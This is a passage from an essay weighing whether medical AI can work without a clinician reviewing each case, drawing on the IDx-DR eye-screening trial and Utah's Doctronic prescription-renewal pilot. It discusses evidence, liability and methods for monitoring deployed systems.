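Most of the arrangements described so far involve a clinician in every case, but Price argues that this should not always be necessary. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, Price thinks hospitals and regulators should for now give clinicians clear, limited duties and support them with training and monitoring. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as a tool that works without a clinician reviewing each case, with experts checking random samples once it is on the market.

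The long-term remedy matters most where specialists are scarce, because a clinic without an eye doctor cannot have one confirm every result. Price therefore wants developers to test their systems with minimal help from clinicians. A trial in which experts correct the software is weak evidence of how it would perform in a clinic without experts.

Before a hospital or regulator drops per-case review, it should be able to show four things:

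- **A bounded task.** The developer has stated which patients, inputs and decisions the system covers, and the system turns away everything else.
- **Performance in the place of use.** Someone has measured how often the system is wrong with the patients, staff and equipment it will actually have.
- **A safe route for uncertain cases.** These reach a person who has the time and skill to deal with them.
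- **An answerable party.** A named organisation accepts responsibility for the system's errors and can pay for the harm.

Many products would fail on the second point. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, cites a study of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Fewer than a third came with performance figures by sex, and under a quarter with figures by age.

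### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices any change, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many do not get them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore.

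A member of the clinic's staff photographs both eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, it recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to grade, it gives no result, and the patient needs new photographs or a specialist.

The FDA authorised the system only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The system is not for pregnant patients, in whom retinopathy can progress quickly, or for people who have symptoms such as persistent blurred vision or have had certain eye treatments. It also does not screen for other conditions, such as glaucoma, that an eye doctor might notice.

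Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where the clinics' own staff took the photographs after brief training. Specialists at a separate reading centre judged the same eyes from more detailed images. The software detected 87.2 percent of the people with more than mild disease (confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2 percent) and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others. It could grade about 96 percent of participants. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, so it matters that an outside centre judged the eyes.

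At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software finds 87 of them, misses 13, and refers about 84 people who do not have it. A specialist examines everyone who is referred and can correct those 84 mistakes, but nobody reviews the 13 missed cases until the next screening.

Whether 13 misses are acceptable depends on what would happen otherwise. If the clinic sent all 1,000 patients to a specialist and only half went, even a specialist who never made a mistake would find just 50 of the 100. Wolf and colleagues tested something close to this in a 2024 trial of 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21, who were younger than the FDA's authorisation covers. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor had an examination within six months. But only 64 percent of those with an abnormal AI result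 then saw a specialist, so a clinic also has to make sure that patients follow up.

Digital Diagnostics has accepted liability for the system's results and carries malpractice insurance. Abràmoff and two co-authors argued in 2020 that developers of autonomous systems should be responsible for harm caused by the output when a clinic uses the product properly and for its authorised purpose. A clinic would presumably still be responsible if it screened a pregnant patient or lost a referral. The company's promise also leaves unclear what it owes one of the 13 patients, since the system would have performed as advertised.

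### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. State law would normally prevent this, but the state can temporarily waive rules for companies that test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

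A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software compares the label with a national network of prescription records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time.

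The agreement covers 192 drugs, so the task is broader than it sounds. Many of the drugs are fairly harmless, such as vitamin D and hay fever tablets. But the list also includes apixaban, a blood thinner whose correct dose can depend on how well the kidneys work, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that is dangerous for people with some kinds of heart disease. Patients may not know that their kidney function has declined, in which case they cannot tell the software. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved requirements for health records and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

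The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The company has described this differently. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they would check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase. A total of 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug, too few to show that the software handles flecainide safely. Checking 10 percent of 1,000 patients would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

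The testing plan lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase.

### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time.

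The 97 percent figure is biased upward because a second physician looked only at the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question it should have asked. The sample was small. According to the state's slides, the reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The state has started an independent evaluation, but the published figures come from the company's own physicians.

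At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals in every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither physician would be ready to approve. In the third phase, those 22 would go straight to the pharmacy, and physicians would later see one or two of them in their sample. Most of the 22 might do no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and said the disagreements analysed so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". It also said there was not yet robust evidence of benefit.

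The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, who considered 31 percent of these referrals overly cautious. One of the founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but the company should then repeat the first phase, because the earlier results would have come from a more cautious system.

Doctronic's best-known figure is that its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. According to the proposal attached to the agreement, that is how often the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its top diagnosis matched in 81 percent of them. Renewing a blood thinner for someone the software has never examined is a different task, so the 91 percent figure is much better evidence about the pilot.

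### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The agreement makes the company responsible for monitoring the system and leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy. It also protects clinicians from certain state disciplinary action if their only part in a renewal is being the named prescriber. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a clinician who made no decision about it.

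It is less clear what the company would owe an injured patient. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, says courts have not worked out whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor. TechTarget reports that she finds the contract unclear on this point. Utah has since listed changes to the terms and conditions "to clarify liability" among its improvements.

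Another human check may also replace a physician's review. The proposal calls pharmacists an "additional layer of clinical oversight", because the software labels its renewals and pharmacists can send any of them to a physician. But pharmacists have many other prescriptions to fill and may not know the patient's recent test results. If Utah comes to rely on them to catch the AI's mistakes, they will need the same time, information and authority as any other reviewer.

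### Where the pilot stands

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both claims could be right, because clinicians may often skip a reassessment they should do.

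The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every decision. That answers the board's worry about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase.

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But according to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included it among the state's pilots in October. The 12-month agreement expired that month unless the state granted the one extension it allows. All the published results come from renewals that a physician reviewed first, so they can't show what happens without that review.

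Utah is nevertheless expanding the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In one, software from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). Two physicians independently approve each of the first 100. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

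These rules are better than Doctronic's because they define failure in advance. (Doctronic's 91 percent would have missed the target, although the two companies may measure agreement differently.) But 100 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. Even if none has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent.

Another company, Legion Health, plans to use AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, but its pilot had not started by early December, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026). The software would have to pass the patient to a clinician if it detected suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. Mello considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warns of scope creep, in which approval for one modest use soon leads to much larger ones.

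### Watching the system instead of each case

If no clinician reviews each output, someone has to monitor the system as a whole, because a faulty update can affect every patient at once, while one doctor's bad habit is limited to that doctor's patients.

Sampling is the simplest method, but it reveals problems slowly when errors are rare. Suppose software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, 1 percent of them seriously wrong, and physicians review 5 percent. Their 100 cases will contain one of the 20 errors on average. If an update triples the error rate, the sample will contain about three. But three or more would turn up by chance in about one month in 12 even if the error rate hadn't changed, so the reviewers might need several months to be sure it had risen. Meanwhile, about 60 patients a month would get a seriously wrong renewal. Reviewing a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs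 would shorten the delay for those drugs.

A drift alarm can react faster. The hospital chooses something a computer can count, such as the share of patients the eye software refers, and sets limits around its usual value. If a clinic normally refers 17 percent of patients and the figure jumps to 30 percent after it replaces a camera, the alarm goes off before anyone knows which results are wrong. A person then has to find out whether the camera, the software or the patients have changed. Price notes, for example, that systems for predicting sepsis became much less accurate when the coronavirus pandemic changed who was in hospital.

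Outcome monitoring measures harm to patients directly. For blood thinners, Utah could compare how often patients have serious bleeding or strokes after AI renewals and after ordinary ones. This would reveal errors that reviewers fail to recognise, but it would take a long time and many patients, and someone would have to link the hospital's records with the company's.

Incident reports depend on the same connection. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who bleeds will probably go to an emergency department, where staff may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know either, because Doctronic updates the patient's medication history but reportedly does not alert that doctor (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). In another set of slides, the State of Utah lists the lack of standard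 reporting for near misses, bias and adverse events among its regulatory gaps.

Price describes a similar problem nationally. A hospital may report an obvious injury to the FDA, but the reporting system has no regular way to capture worse performance in one group of patients. Most reports concern technical faults, but problems with how people used a device were four times as likely to involve harm.

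Finally, somebody needs the power to switch the system off and a way to know when to use it. In Utah, either the state office or the company can end the agreement at any time. This gives the office strong formal authority, but it depends largely on monthly reports that the company writes, and the agreement does not say what result would trigger a shutdown. If the system were shut down, patients whose medicine was about to run out would need another way to renew it that week.

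### A job that may belong to nobody

Institutional oversight, like per-case review, can fail because everyone assumes that somebody else is doing it. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who work on medical AI, mostly in the United States, including clinicians, computer scientists and legal experts. Nearly all knew that AI systems can become less accurate over time, but none described a well-resourced, structured programme for maintaining these systems, even at large academic hospitals.

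A chief medical informatics officer said that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each model once a year. Another participant recalled a laboratory computer system whose wrong results went unnoticed for six months, until a researcher saw that the data made no sense. The example is more worrying because the system was apparently ordinary hospital software rather than AI, and a wrong laboratory value is usually easier to recognise than a slightly worse prediction.

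Owens and colleagues offer two explanations. Hospitals reward people for introducing new tools and give little credit for maintaining old ones. Hospitals may also benefit from not looking for problems, because courts do not always hold them liable for harm they say they never knew about. The interviews can't show how often hospitals deliberately avoid finding out. The researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts and recommendations. All the participants did some academic research, so hospitals without research staff might be doing even less.

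Some participants had built their own checks. One team tracked whether its predictions were drifting and found that "they always do", partly because people work differently on Mondays and Fridays. Someone therefore has to distinguish normal variation from a fault when an alarm goes off, and needs paid time to do it. A hospital that cannot name that person is not ready to drop per-case review. But keeping the review would not solve the problem, because clinicians who see one case at a time cannot reliably detect drift either.

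### The arguments for leaving the clinician out and for keeping one

One argument for removing per-case review is that review can reduce accuracy. When an AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct, and on some complex reasoning tasks AI systems already do better alone than people who use them. Review also causes delay, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a signature can come to harm even if no one makes a clinical mistake. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These are the company's figures, and the pilot has not yet shown that it reduces the problem.

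The argument for keeping a clinician rests on things that accuracy figures don't measure. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warns that under such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". According to Bar-Ilan University, the forthcoming article *The Duty to Care* argues that notice and a choice are not enough to protect patients, who are often anxious, confused or dependent on professional judgement. Someone who urgently needs a refill may agree to anything on the screen. A patient who wants to stop an antidepressant may tell a doctor they trust but not mention it on a form that asks about side effects.

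I find this a convincing reason for patients to have a clinician, but a less convincing reason for a clinician to approve every output. A physician who reads what Doctronic's software collected, without speaking to the patient, adds little context and obtains no better consent. The same physician could help patients more by seeing them once a year to ask whether they still need the drug. The Utah agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a medicine before seeing a clinician. An insured company can compensate a patient but cannot reconsider a treatment with them, so neither kind of responsibility replaces the other.

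*The Duty to Care* also treats a rule requiring a human in the loop as insufficient. So people who want to keep clinicians for the sake of their relationship with patients should also be dissatisfied with hurried review of each case.

### Where the evidence supports removal

Screening for diabetic eye disease has the best case for working without a clinician checking each result. The task is narrow, a 2018 trial tested the AI in ordinary primary care clinics, specialists see the patients with positive results, and the developer accepts liability. The case is strongest for clinics whose patients would otherwise go unexamined. A clinic whose patients already see an eye doctor every year has less to gain and would lose the chance of finding other diseases. All clinics using the AI need to monitor their own results, since their patients may differ from those in the trial.

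Mammograms that software confidently classes as normal are good candidates to leave unread, but the evidence for doing so is a calculation from a study in which radiologists still read them. A screening programme should test leaving them unread before adopting the practice.

Routine prescription renewals still need a clinician to check each case. For low-risk drugs, Utah could reasonably move to review after the fact if the state first sets a pass mark and the independent evaluation then confirms the early results. Clinicians should keep reviewing renewals of blood thinners and heart-rhythm drugs before they are issued until enough patients have used the system for those drugs and the software has access to relevant test results. There is even less evidence for first acne prescriptions and psychiatric renewals, because their pilots have only just begun or have not begun.

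The evidence does not support removing clinicians from the checking of AI-written notes, where serious errors are still common and the clinician who was in the room can correct some of them. It also does not support removing clinicians from decisions such as whether to start insulin or have a caesarean section. Even a very accurate system would need information about which risks the patient is willing to take, and many patients work that out only by talking it through with someone.
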